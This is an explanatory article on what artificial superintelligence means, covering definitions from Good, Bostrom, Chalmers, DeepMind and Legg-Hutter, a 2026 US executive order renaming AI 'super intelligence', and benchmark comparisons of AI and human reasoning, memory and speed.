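# Artificial superintelligence: what it would mean to outperform humans in every cognitive domain, and whether it is a matter of when or if

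## What is superintelligence, and where does the idea come from?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human performance across all or virtually all cognitive domains. A cognitive domain is a broad kind of mental ability, such as abstract reasoning, processing speed or working memory (holding information in mind and manipulating it while doing a task). The idea is about sixty years old, and for most of that time it interested mainly a small circle of mathematicians, philosophers and futurists. Now several large companies have made ASI their stated goal, and members of the US Congress want to ban it. Both supporters and opponents often treat its arrival as a question of when, not if.

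### Narrow AI, AGI and ASI

Writers on AI commonly sort systems by how many kinds of task they can do and how well they do them.

Narrow AI does one kind of task. The best chess programs, for example, beat every human player but can't write a letter. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches a person across most cognitive tasks. Such a system could start work as a bookkeeper, retrain as a paralegal, and do either job about as well as an ordinary employee. A single artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be far better than the best mathematicians at proving theorems, the best diplomats at negotiating, and the best biologists at designing experiments.

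A chess program with superhuman skill is not a superintelligence, because its skill is limited to chess. Today's leading AI systems can do a much wider range of tasks than any chess program, and researchers disagree about whether to call them AGI.

Most of those leading systems are language models, programs that have learned from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage and can use this ability to answer questions or write code. Training is the stage in which an automatic procedure gradually adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model to improve its output. Compute is the amount of calculation that training or running a model takes. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare systems with each other or with people. An AI agent is a system that works through a job of many steps with little supervision. Today's agents are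 usually language models with tools such as a web browser.

### From the "ultraintelligent machine" to a company goal

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked on German ciphers with Alan Turing during the Second World War, gave the idea its first well-known definition in 1965. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined such a machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". It would therefore have to outperform even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. Good inferred that it could design still better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion".

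The philosopher Nick Bostrom did the most to establish the word "superintelligence". *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) uses it for an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". These fields include scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, so a machine that could only calculate, however fast, would not qualify.

Bostrom deliberately left open what a superintelligence would be made of and whether it would be conscious. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers, or brain tissue grown in a laboratory, though the "artificial" in ASI narrows this to machines.

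He ruled out companies and the scientific community, although both can do things that no single person can. He argued that they are not intellects and that in many fields they do much worse than one human brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". This exclusion matters to the "when" question because, if large organisations counted, superintelligence would have existed for centuries. The line may be harder to draw for machines, since thousands of copies of one model working together look partly like a company and partly like a single mind.

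Bostrom's wording shifted over the years. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay for an online magazine's annual question, Bostrom (2009) described a general intelligence that would far outdo the best human brains "in every significant cognitive domain". By intelligence he meant the whole range of mental capacities, including creativity and social intuition as well as "book-smarts". In his 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, he gave the definition that people now quote most often, tentatively defining a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom pointed out that a chess program doesn't meet this definition, because it is good only at chess.

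The qualifiers "practically every", "every significant" and "virtually all" in these definitions allow for a superintelligence that is worse than people at something minor. What counts as minor is open to argument, and other definitions are stricter. But the core idea has been stable. In December 2026 Guy Zidkia, the head of an AI start-up, explained superintelligence to *Newsweek* as intelligence that "surpasses the best human minds across virtually every field", which is close to Bostrom's wording from 1998.

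AI companies adopted superintelligence as a goal between about 2023 and 2025. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, originally aimed to build AGI. In 2023 it began writing publicly that superintelligence might come within the decade, and it set up a team to work out how people could control one. Ilya Sutskever, who had co-led that team, left in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only planned product is a safe superintelligence. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was now aiming beyond AGI, at superintelligence. Meta created Meta Superintelligence Labs that summer, and Microsoft announced a superintelligence team in the autumn.

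Some people in the industry now mean something more extreme than Bostrom's definition requires. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently wrote of "superintelligence that is 1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". It is not obvious what measure of intelligence "1000x" refers to.

### The US government's "super intelligence"

Since the autumn of 2026 the term has had a second, largely unrelated meaning, as a new name for AI. On September 22 President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", and that US documents would switch to "super intelligence". Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, noted that superintelligence already meant intelligence beyond human capabilities, and that it was unclear whether Trump intended to invoke that idea.

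A week later he signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The White House described it in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) as an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". Federal agencies are to use "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The law firm Wiley explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their old wording unless the government or Congress changes them.

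The order defines super intelligence as whatever US law already counts as AI. The statute covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment, for objectives that people set. Spam filters and phone route planners fit this definition, which doesn't require a system to outperform humans at anything.

The White House justified the new name by saying that today's most advanced systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence", but the definition contains no test of capability. Trump's social media followers had voted on the label. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 65% of more than 50,000 votes favoured "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence", and that the order cites no other consultation.

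The website of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops voluntary AI standards, confirms this. A topic page from 2017 is now titled *Super intelligence*. NIST modified the page on September 30, the day after the order. It still links to the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, so its subject is plainly the same. On another page, titled *artificial intelligence*, NIST explains that it is updating its communications to include the new term "as directed", and that many of its earlier publications use the old one.

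Other agencies mix the two terms. The *Newsweek* article *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes a State Department page that calls an international supply-chain agreement the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and uses "AI" four times further down.

Spelling helps distinguish the two meanings, though not reliably. The technology industry usually writes "superintelligence" as one word, while the order uses two capitalized words. Yet Representative Ted Lieu of California used two words for the technical idea when he promised that Congress would not adopt the new name. He made an exception for any advanced language model that meets, or nearly meets, "the high bar of super intelligence".

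Context is a better guide. In the same week as Trump's UN speech, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described it as a stand against "one type of AI". Under the federal definition, the proposal would seem to outlaw spam filters.

The federal definition may still change. The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and to advise whether it should replace the one in the statute. The 60 days ended at the end of November, and Giella still gave the September definition in her December 6 article.

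### "When, not if": four different claims

In the federal sense, super intelligence has existed for decades and there is nothing left to predict. In Bostrom's sense there is a real dispute, and one side of it has a slogan: ASI is a matter of when, not if. Put plainly, somebody will build an AI that far exceeds people in virtually all cognitive domains, and only the date is open. People who repeat the slogan may have any of four claims in mind, and they often slide from one to another:

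- ASI is possible. No law of nature, and nothing about computation or intelligence, rules out such a machine.
- ASI is likely eventually. Given enough time, somebody will probably build one.
- ASI is inevitable. Somebody will build one whatever governments and companies decide, and no war, shortage or other disaster will prevent it for good.
- ASI is near. Somebody will build one within a few years, or a couple of decades at most.

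If ASI is inevitable, it is also likely and possible, but it could be possible without being likely, or likely without being inevitable. A bridge across the Bering Strait may well be possible, but nobody has built one because neither Russia nor the United States has wanted it enough to pay for it. Strictly speaking, only someone who believes ASI is inevitable can say it is a matter of "when, not if". Someone who puts the chance at 90 percent still accepts that it may never be built.

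Whether ASI is inevitable is a separate question from how soon it might arrive. It could be inevitable but centuries away, or five years away on present trends but still avoidable, since governments might agree to stop the work before then.

Bostrom continued to think superintelligence was possible while changing his mind about when it would arrive, or at least about how much anyone could know about the timing. In 1998 he set out a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. In 2009, using almost the same definition, he wrote that the prospect "does not seem imminent". He thought even human-level AI might take a couple of decades, many decades or centuries, and that people should take each of these possibilities seriously.

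In the earlier paper, Bostrom also considered how long computers would keep getting faster. He wrote that studies of what is physically feasible show at best what will happen if people want it to, and even then they do not show when. The same caution applies to ASI. A convincing argument that a machine could outthink people would show that ASI is possible, but not whether anyone will pay for it, whether anyone will be allowed to build it, or how long the work would take.

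Political positions combine claims about whether superintelligence is near and whether it is inevitable. Wang has warned that it is coming soon. Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in December 2026 and again asked Congress to ban superintelligence. He can agree with Wang about the date, which would explain his urgency, and still reject "when, not if", because a ban makes sense only if superintelligence is not inevitable.

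## Whom must the machine beat, and by how much?

Good and Bostrom both compared the machine with the cleverest individual people. Later authors have changed which people it must beat, by how much, and with what time and tools allowed to each side. A machine can therefore be a superintelligence by one author's definition and fall well short of another's. Anyone who forecasts the arrival of ASI, or wants to ban it by law, has to choose a definition first.

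### Who is on the human side

The chapter *What are AGI and superintelligence?* in the online book *Keep the Future Human* points out that people differ so much in ability that there is no single "human level" for a machine to reach. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers avoided this problem by defining three levels. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one far above human level. He suggested that the gap between an AI++ and the most intelligent human should be at least as wide as the gap between that human and a mouse.

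*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, grades AI systems by percentile against adults who already have the skill in question. For writing English, the comparison group includes only people who are literate and fluent in English. A "Competent" system (Level 2) does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, and an "Exceptional" system reaches the 99th.

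At Level 5, "Superhuman", a system outperforms 100% of humans. The program Stockfish does this at chess, so it is a superhuman narrow AI. A system that outperformed all humans at most tasks, across a wide range of non-physical work, would be an ASI. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, though he won one of the six games. It is rated only Level 4, so winning one match against the best human is evidently not enough for Level 5.

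Level 5 also covers tasks that no human can do, so a machine that could do them would outperform everyone. Morris and colleagues suggest that an ASI might decode thoughts from brain signals or communicate with animals.

All of these compare the machine with individuals. A machine could outdo every living physicist and still achieve less than all physicists do together, so some definitions also compare it with groups. Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about making advanced AI safe, says that a superintelligence's estimates should be at least as good as those of any human or human group. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI has gone further and talked about ASI as more intelligent than all humans put together.

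DeepMind's more recent definition also compares the machine with groups of people. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, June 2026, later revised) describes an ASI as a system that exceeds large collectives of human experts at virtually everything people do. The standard is the best result that a large, well-coordinated group could achieve, whether it comes from one brilliant member or from a team. Real organisations lose a lot of effort to rivalry and duplicated work, so this hypothetical group would beat any actual organisation of its size.

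They had a practical reason for setting such a high standard. One ASI might consist of millions of copies working in parallel, and comparing it with groups avoids having to decide whether those copies are one mind or many. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, co-wrote both DeepMind papers, so the standard has risen even within one researcher's work.

### How large a lead

Morris and colleagues set no minimum lead, so a system slightly better than the best human at nearly everything would reach Level 5. Arbital is stricter. It distinguishes "weakly superhuman" performance, which beats all humans most of the time, from "strongly superhuman" performance, which beats all of them by a significant margin. Under its definition, a superintelligence must be strongly superhuman wherever that is possible.

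A machine can't beat humans at every task. Two competent players of tic-tac-toe always draw, so no machine can do better than a careful child. A definition that required superintelligence to beat humans at everything would therefore rule it out. Arbital's definition also accepts "optimal" performance, meaning that nothing could do better.

Chalmers's mouse comparison sets the highest standard and is the hardest to apply. AI+ requires only a ranking by intelligence, while AI++ requires a scale that can measure the distance from a mouse to Einstein and compare it with the machine's lead over humans. No existing test covers both mice and physicists. Chalmers acknowledged that his argument assumes intelligence can be compared between systems, and he assumed a measure for doing so as a simplification.

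People who work on AI safety also argue about how large a lead the word "superintelligence" implies. In *Why are we giving up on plain "superintelligence" so quickly?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected to reserving the word for overwhelmingly strong systems. The commenter wrote that if most researchers end up studying "weak superintelligences", the strict usage will only produce annoying conversations.

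A machine might count as superintelligent without beating the best people at anything. Genewein and colleagues point out that a system that only matched human experts, but across a broad set of tasks, would arguably be a form of superintelligence. No human is an expert cardiologist, tax lawyer and structural engineer at once. They place such a system between AGI and ASI.

### Time and tools

Chalmers doesn't count speed alone as intelligence. A mind of ordinary ability running a thousand times faster than a human brain could do a year's thinking in under nine hours, but it still wouldn't be an AI+. Genewein and colleagues do count speed. They ask for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and knowledge available in 2010, and that finishes in a tenth of the time or less. For a group of 30,000,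 the system would have to outperform 300,000 person-years of expert work in at most a year.

The definition limits the humans to 2010 technology because people with better technology and textbooks can do more. If they always had the latest tools, the standard for ASI would rise every time AI improved. In the extreme case, the humans could build an ASI and count its solution as their own. Genewein and colleagues judge that ten years with 2010 technology would not be enough to build one.

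Fixing the date keeps the standard from moving, but it also makes the test impossible to run, because nobody can assemble 30,000 experts and make them forget everything since 2010. The nearest substitute would be to compare the machine with what a whole research field achieved over a past decade.

Comparing a machine with people as they were at a fixed date isn't always right either. Morris and colleagues left open whether people should have tools, including AI tools, when researchers compare a machine with them. Their example is the self-driving car, where the useful comparison is with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is who would otherwise be on the road.

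OpenAI now seems to favour comparing the machine with people who can use AI. Its April policy report describes systems that outperform the smartest humans even when they have AI assistance, according to a short news item, *Superintelligence AI can outperform smartest humans using AI* (Tiwari, 2026). This comparison only works if the assistant is a weaker system, because a person with access to the superintelligence itself could copy its answers and do at least as well.

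Genewein and colleagues also consider a test called "human obsolescence", in which people can use the machine. Under this test, a system is an ASI if it does virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of humans. For example, a system might design drugs first by itself and then with 10,000 chemists who can check, correct and redirect it. If the chemists make virtually no difference, the system passes the test for drug design. To be an ASI, it would have to pass in every domain.

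They decided against this version for two reasons. It might set a much higher bar, because people may be able to add something useful to AI systems that are already far beyond human level. The name could also mislead readers, because even if humans had no thinking left to contribute, somebody would still have to decide which results people find useful and worthwhile.

### The Legg-Hutter score

All these comparisons require someone to choose the tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of defining AGI by superior performance, because the people making the claim choose the tasks and can widen or narrow the set afterwards. Defining ASI this way has the same weakness. In 2007 Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a formal measure that avoids the choice by including every task a computer could set. Their measure also provides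 the kind of numerical scale that Chalmers's mouse comparison needs.

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) condenses dozens of informal definitions of intelligence into one, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to those actions with observations and rewards.

In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a capable agent notices after a while and changes its guess. The rewards define the goal, so each environment is also a task.

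The score is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), added up over every environment μ in E

- **π** (pi) is the agent. It could be a program or a person pressing keys.
- **μ** (mu) is one environment.
- **E** is the set of all computable environments, meaning those whose behaviour, including any randomness, a computer program could describe. The total reward in each can never exceed 1.
- **V(μ, π)** is the expected reward: the total that agent π would collect in environment μ on average, between 0 and 1.
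- **K(μ)** is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. A long random string has high complexity.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- **Υ** (upsilon) is the resulting score.

The weights are necessary because infinitely many environments can't all count equally in a finite total. Legg and Hutter chose to favour simple ones because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, but a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next. An agent that tries the simple rule first will do better on average if simple environments carry more weight.

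Suppose only three tasks existed, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits. Their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

| Agent | Reward on 1-bit task | Reward on 2-bit task | Reward on 3-bit task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Generalist | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.6 |
| Perfect agent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |

The specialist is unbeatable at the hardest task but scores only about a fifth as much as the generalist. Legg and Hutter use the same reasoning to explain why Deep Blue would score very low. It excels in one fairly complex environment, which has a tiny weight, and fails nearly everywhere else.

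The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as one it might be in, and gives simpler ones a higher probability. After each observation, it raises the probability of the environments that predicted the observation well and lowers that of the others. It then takes the action with the highest expected future reward across the environments that remain possible. Genewein and colleagues treat AIXI as the endpoint of the scale, with ASI somewhere below it.

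Even AIXI, which has the best weighted average performance over all environments, can lose to a less intelligent player in some of them. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or No?". The player gets the note for each "Yes", but is shot for saying "Yes" in the thirteenth round. Any intelligent player would have learned to answer "Yes" by then, while one who hadn't spotted the pattern might answer "No" and survive.

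No real computer can calculate the score or run AIXI, because no program can calculate K in general. You can keep finding shorter programs that describe an environment, but to be sure that one is the shortest, you would have to know what every shorter program does. Some of those run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them all.

Approximation helps only partly. In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter showed that no finite computation can approximate AIXI itself, though one can approximate an agent that does almost as well. According to Genewein and colleagues, brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of computing power for steady gains. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness proposed an approximate test because the original isn't suitable for evaluating real agents directly.

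### Does the score measure what matters?

An average over all computable worlds may be a poor measure of performance in this one. The weights make the problem worse because, as *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out, almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100 bits. A hundred bits can store only about 12 characters of plain text. Tasks such as running a hospital or negotiating a treaty would take vastly more to describe, so they would barely affect the score.

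Legg and Hutter wondered whether people would score much higher on this measure than some machine learning algorithms, because much of the human brain specialises in handling information from the senses. A machine could therefore outscore all of humanity and still lack the skills needed for practical work, such as working in a hospital.

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, raise the objection themselves. They reply that one could restrict the set to tasks of current or future human interest, but that this requires strong assumptions about which worlds matter, and a strict cut-off would void many of the mathematical guarantees about AIXI. A gentler option is to change the reference machine, the idealised computer on which K measures the length of programs. On a suitable machine, the environments that people care about would have shorter programs and so more weight. Genewein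 and colleagues add that they don't use the score literally. They use it to show what happens to the idea of intelligence as the range of tasks widens.

Changing the reference machine brings back the choice that the score was supposed to remove. Theorists often treat the choice of machine as unimportant, because any such machine can imitate any other with an interpreter program of fixed length. But each bit of that program can change an environment's weight by a factor of two, so a 20-bit interpreter can change it by a factor of about a million.

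In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that the choice of reference machine can greatly change an agent's score. They constructed an environment that stops all rewards forever as soon as the agent departs from a chosen policy, and a reference machine that gives this environment a very large weight. If the chosen policy is to do nothing, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. An AIXI agent designed for an ordinary reference machine scores close to zero when it is measured with another rigged one.

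They consider such machines unnatural, but nobody has satisfactorily defined a natural one. Legg and Hutter had expected the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. They may well be right, in which case the score is more robust than the rigged examples suggest. But someone still has to choose the machine, much as someone has to choose the tasks in an ordinary benchmark.

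### One system, many verdicts

Suppose a company builds a model called Heron that is reliably a little better at every intellectual task than the best living person working without AI. The company first runs one copy at human speed. Later it buys more computers and runs 100,000 copies, each at twenty times that speed.

| Definition | One copy | 100,000 fast copies |
|---|---|---|
| Good; Bostrom | No, the lead is too small | Yes, if the copies count as one mind |
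| Chalmers, AI+ | Yes | Yes |
| Chalmers, AI++ | No | Probably not |
| Morris and colleagues, Level 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Arbital | No, not strongly superhuman | Probably |
| OpenAI, all humans put together | No | Probably not |
| OpenAI, humans with AI assistance | Depends on the assistant | Probably, if the assistant is weaker |
| Genewein and colleagues, expert groups | No | Yes, if the copies coordinate well |
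| Genewein and colleagues, human obsolescence | No | Probably |
| Legg-Hutter score | No pass mark | No pass mark |

For Chalmers, the extra speed makes no difference, and it is unclear whether a group of copies is more intelligent than one. Thinking time doesn't affect the Legg-Hutter score either, because the environment waits for each of the agent's moves.

The machine passes DeepMind's main test only with the extra computers. In one year, its 100,000 copies do the equivalent of two million years of top-level expert work, nearly seven times what 30,000 people could do in ten years. The copies would probably also pass the obsolescence test, since adding those 30,000 people would increase the available labour by only 1.5%.

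On some problems, no system could meet the tenfold speed requirement. If a question can be answered only by following patients for ten years, faster thinking won't answer it in one. Genewein and colleagues list such experiments among the basic limits on any ASI, so their test makes most sense for problems where thinking is the slow part. On those problems, the company could go from having no ASI to having one by buying more computers, without changing the model.

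## How do machines compare with people in abstract reasoning, working memory and speed?

Nobody can run DeepMind's test against expert groups, so researchers compare machines with people one ability at a time. Psychologists have tested people this way for more than a century, and AI researchers have borrowed their methods. By these measures, AI systems are far above human level in some domains and below it in others, an uneven profile that researchers often call "jagged".

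### Ten abilities from human psychology

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, is the most widely used classification of human mental abilities. It is based on studies in which researchers give many tests to many people, then use a statistical method called factor analysis to find groups of tests on which the same people do well. For instance, people who are good at repeating lists of digits also tend to be good at repeating lists of words, which suggests that both tests depend on the same ability. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, between ten and twenty broad abilities below it, and many narrow ones, such as memory span, at the bottom.

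In CHC theory, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, working memory and processing speed are separate broad abilities. They are related but don't rise and fall together. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) notes that they peak at different ages, and that raw processing speed declines from about 18 or 19.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) turned the theory into a test for machines. It defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores machines on ten domains, each worth 10%, and a system scoring 100% would be an AGI. In people, reasoning tests predict performance on many other tests, which might justify giving reasoning more weight. Hendrycks and colleagues kept the weights equal because the same correlation may not hold for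 machines.

They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Domain (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
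| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Nearly two-thirds of the improvement came from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. The total score can hide serious weaknesses, as its inventors acknowledge. For example, a system could score 90% and still be unable to remember anything from one day to the next.

Both models are now old, and no scores for 2026 models seem to have been published. In August 2026 the Hendrycks and colleagues website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so 57% is a 2025 result, not an estimate of current AI performance. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) gives a more recent but much less formal assessment. Ethan Mollick tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release in November and judged it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He found that it still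 fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but that simple errors no longer explained the gaps.

Tests designed for people may also not measure the same thing in machines. Psychologists have standardised their tests so that different examiners get the same result, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that this doesn't guarantee the tests remain valid for an artificial system. Asking someone to repeat nine digits shows how much they can hold in mind, but it shows much less about a language model, which can copy the digits from the text it is processing.

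### Where human tests run out

A perfect score on this test would not indicate superintelligence, because the score in each domain tops out at roughly the level of a well-educated adult. A model that reads a long novel in ten seconds gets the same 1% for reading speed as one that reads it at a human pace.

Two Google DeepMind papers from early 2026 propose comparing models with the whole range of human scores. One of them, *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), subtracts the average human score from the model's score and divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores vary. The resulting z-score is 0 for a model that equals the human average and 1 for a model one standard deviation above it.

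Their worked example compares two Google models on the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, and on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. The last column gives the z-score for a perfect performance.

| Test | Human average | Standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 out of 15 | 3.5 | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 14.25 (z = 2.29) | z = 2.50 |
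| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% (z = −1.02) | 75% (z = 0.47) | z = 1.57 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top 2 or 3 percent of competitors at mathematics but roughly the bottom sixth of people at visual puzzles. Morris and colleagues measure this unevenness by the standard deviation of a model's z-scores, which falls from 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model is better at both tasks but improved more at visual puzzles. Two tests are far too few to characterise a model, and Morris and colleagues offer the figures only to illustrate the method.

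A machine with a perfect AIME score would be only 2.5 standard deviations above the average competitor, and a few teenagers also get perfect scores. A test on which some people get full marks can show that a machine is as good as the best of them, but not that it is far better. Morris and colleagues also suggest capping z-scores at about 3, partly because a task that no human can do would otherwise produce an infinite score. The cap is sensible for measuring unevenness, but it removes the information that would distinguish an ASI from a very capable AGI.

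The other DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), proposes ranking systems by the percentage of people they outperform. It divides cognition into ten faculties that only partly overlap with the ten domains of 2025. They include attention, social cognition and metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. Systems would be compared with a representative sample of adults who had at least finished secondary school, tested under the same conditions. A system in the 99th percentile on all ten faculties could match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would want further evidence before drawing conclusions, since no practical sample covers the full range of human ability. They haven't scored any real systems yet. Several of the faculties have few good tests, and many existing tests are public, so models may have seen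 the answers in training.

### Abstract reasoning: from puzzles to new games

Hendrycks and colleagues test on-the-spot reasoning with problems that memorised knowledge can't solve. In one deduction problem, Mark spent last night either at the gym or with his teacher. If he drove, he didn't go to the gym. He would visit his teacher only by appointment, and he had none. It follows that Mark went to the gym and didn't drive.

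Four of the ten points are for induction, or working out a rule from examples. The test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, where each puzzle is a grid of patterns with one missing. A model gets half the points for solving the puzzles as pictures and half for solving them as verbal descriptions, and needs to reach the 90th percentile of people for full marks. Another item tests whether the model can keep track of what other people know. For example, a can of crisps has gone mouldy inside, and Mary picks it up and walks to the till. The model is asked whether she is likely to know about the mould.

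Psychologists use the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test to measure mental flexibility. The player has to work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, told only whether each choice is right or wrong, and the rule later changes without warning. GPT-5 earned no marks for card sorting, though it earned full marks for deduction, planning and understanding what others know, and half marks for induction.

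Some of those lost points may reflect poor visual perception more than poor reasoning. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the AGI definition, and Laura Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's puzzles when given descriptions instead of images, and then outperformed most people. They also report that when an engineer enlarged some ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic, the models did much worse, although people would barely notice the difference.

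In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a more demanding test of reasoning. It consists of 135 small games without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then plan a solution. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* says the games isolate abstract reasoning while combining the novelty, ambiguity and planning that real-world tasks demand.

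People could solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, and at first AI models could solve almost none. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to the blogger ddxgz's notes on the ARC Prize results, *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that by September GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and 100% on the same two setups, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

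The two setups differ in their scaffold, the ordinary program code around a language model that gives it tools, memory and a working procedure. ARC Prize uses the same standard scaffold for every company's models. The adapted scaffold, which is specific to OpenAI, lets the model keep its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and carry forward a compressed record of what it has already explored (吴, 2026, *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*). A person working under the standard setup would be a bit like a chess player who can see the moves so far but has forgotten the reasons for them.

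吴 concludes that the lower score comes closer to measuring the model alone, while the higher one measures a complete, specially optimised system. The complete system seems more relevant for judging whether something is an ASI, since nobody uses a model without a scaffold. Burnell and colleagues also favour testing whole systems, because developers often don't reveal the separate parts. They admit that this resembles calling a person more intelligent because they have a calculator.

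A score of 100% shows that the system can learn unfamiliar games about as well as people, which critics of language models had long doubted. It can't show superintelligence, because people can solve all the games too. It also doesn't guarantee competence in ordinary work. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but only 59.3% on a test of complex professional tasks and 41.4% on one that resembles real office procedures. 吴 attributes the difference to how clear the rules are and how easily someone can check the answers. ARC Prize said it wasn't claiming GPT-6 Astra was an AGI.

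### Abstract reasoning: new mathematics

Unsolved mathematical problems can show whether a model surpasses what people have achieved. They are also a good test of original reasoning, since a model can't have memorised an answer that no one knew. Genewein and colleagues list several results that AI systems produced in 2026.

One is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to set a row of switches so that they satisfy a long list of conditions, such as "switch 4 is on, or switch 9 is off, or switch 20 is on". Each extra switch doubles the number of settings to try, and 50 switches have about a quadrillion. Faster methods than trying every setting existed, but the hypothesis held that even the best would need time that grows exponentially with the number of switches. Researchers had used this assumption for more than twenty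 years to argue that other problems were hard too. In October, models at OpenAI and Anthropic found methods whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially.

Here machines outperformed an entire research field over more than a decade, which is close to the standard that Genewein and colleagues set for ASI. But this is a single problem, and people could understand the answer. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days of the announcement.

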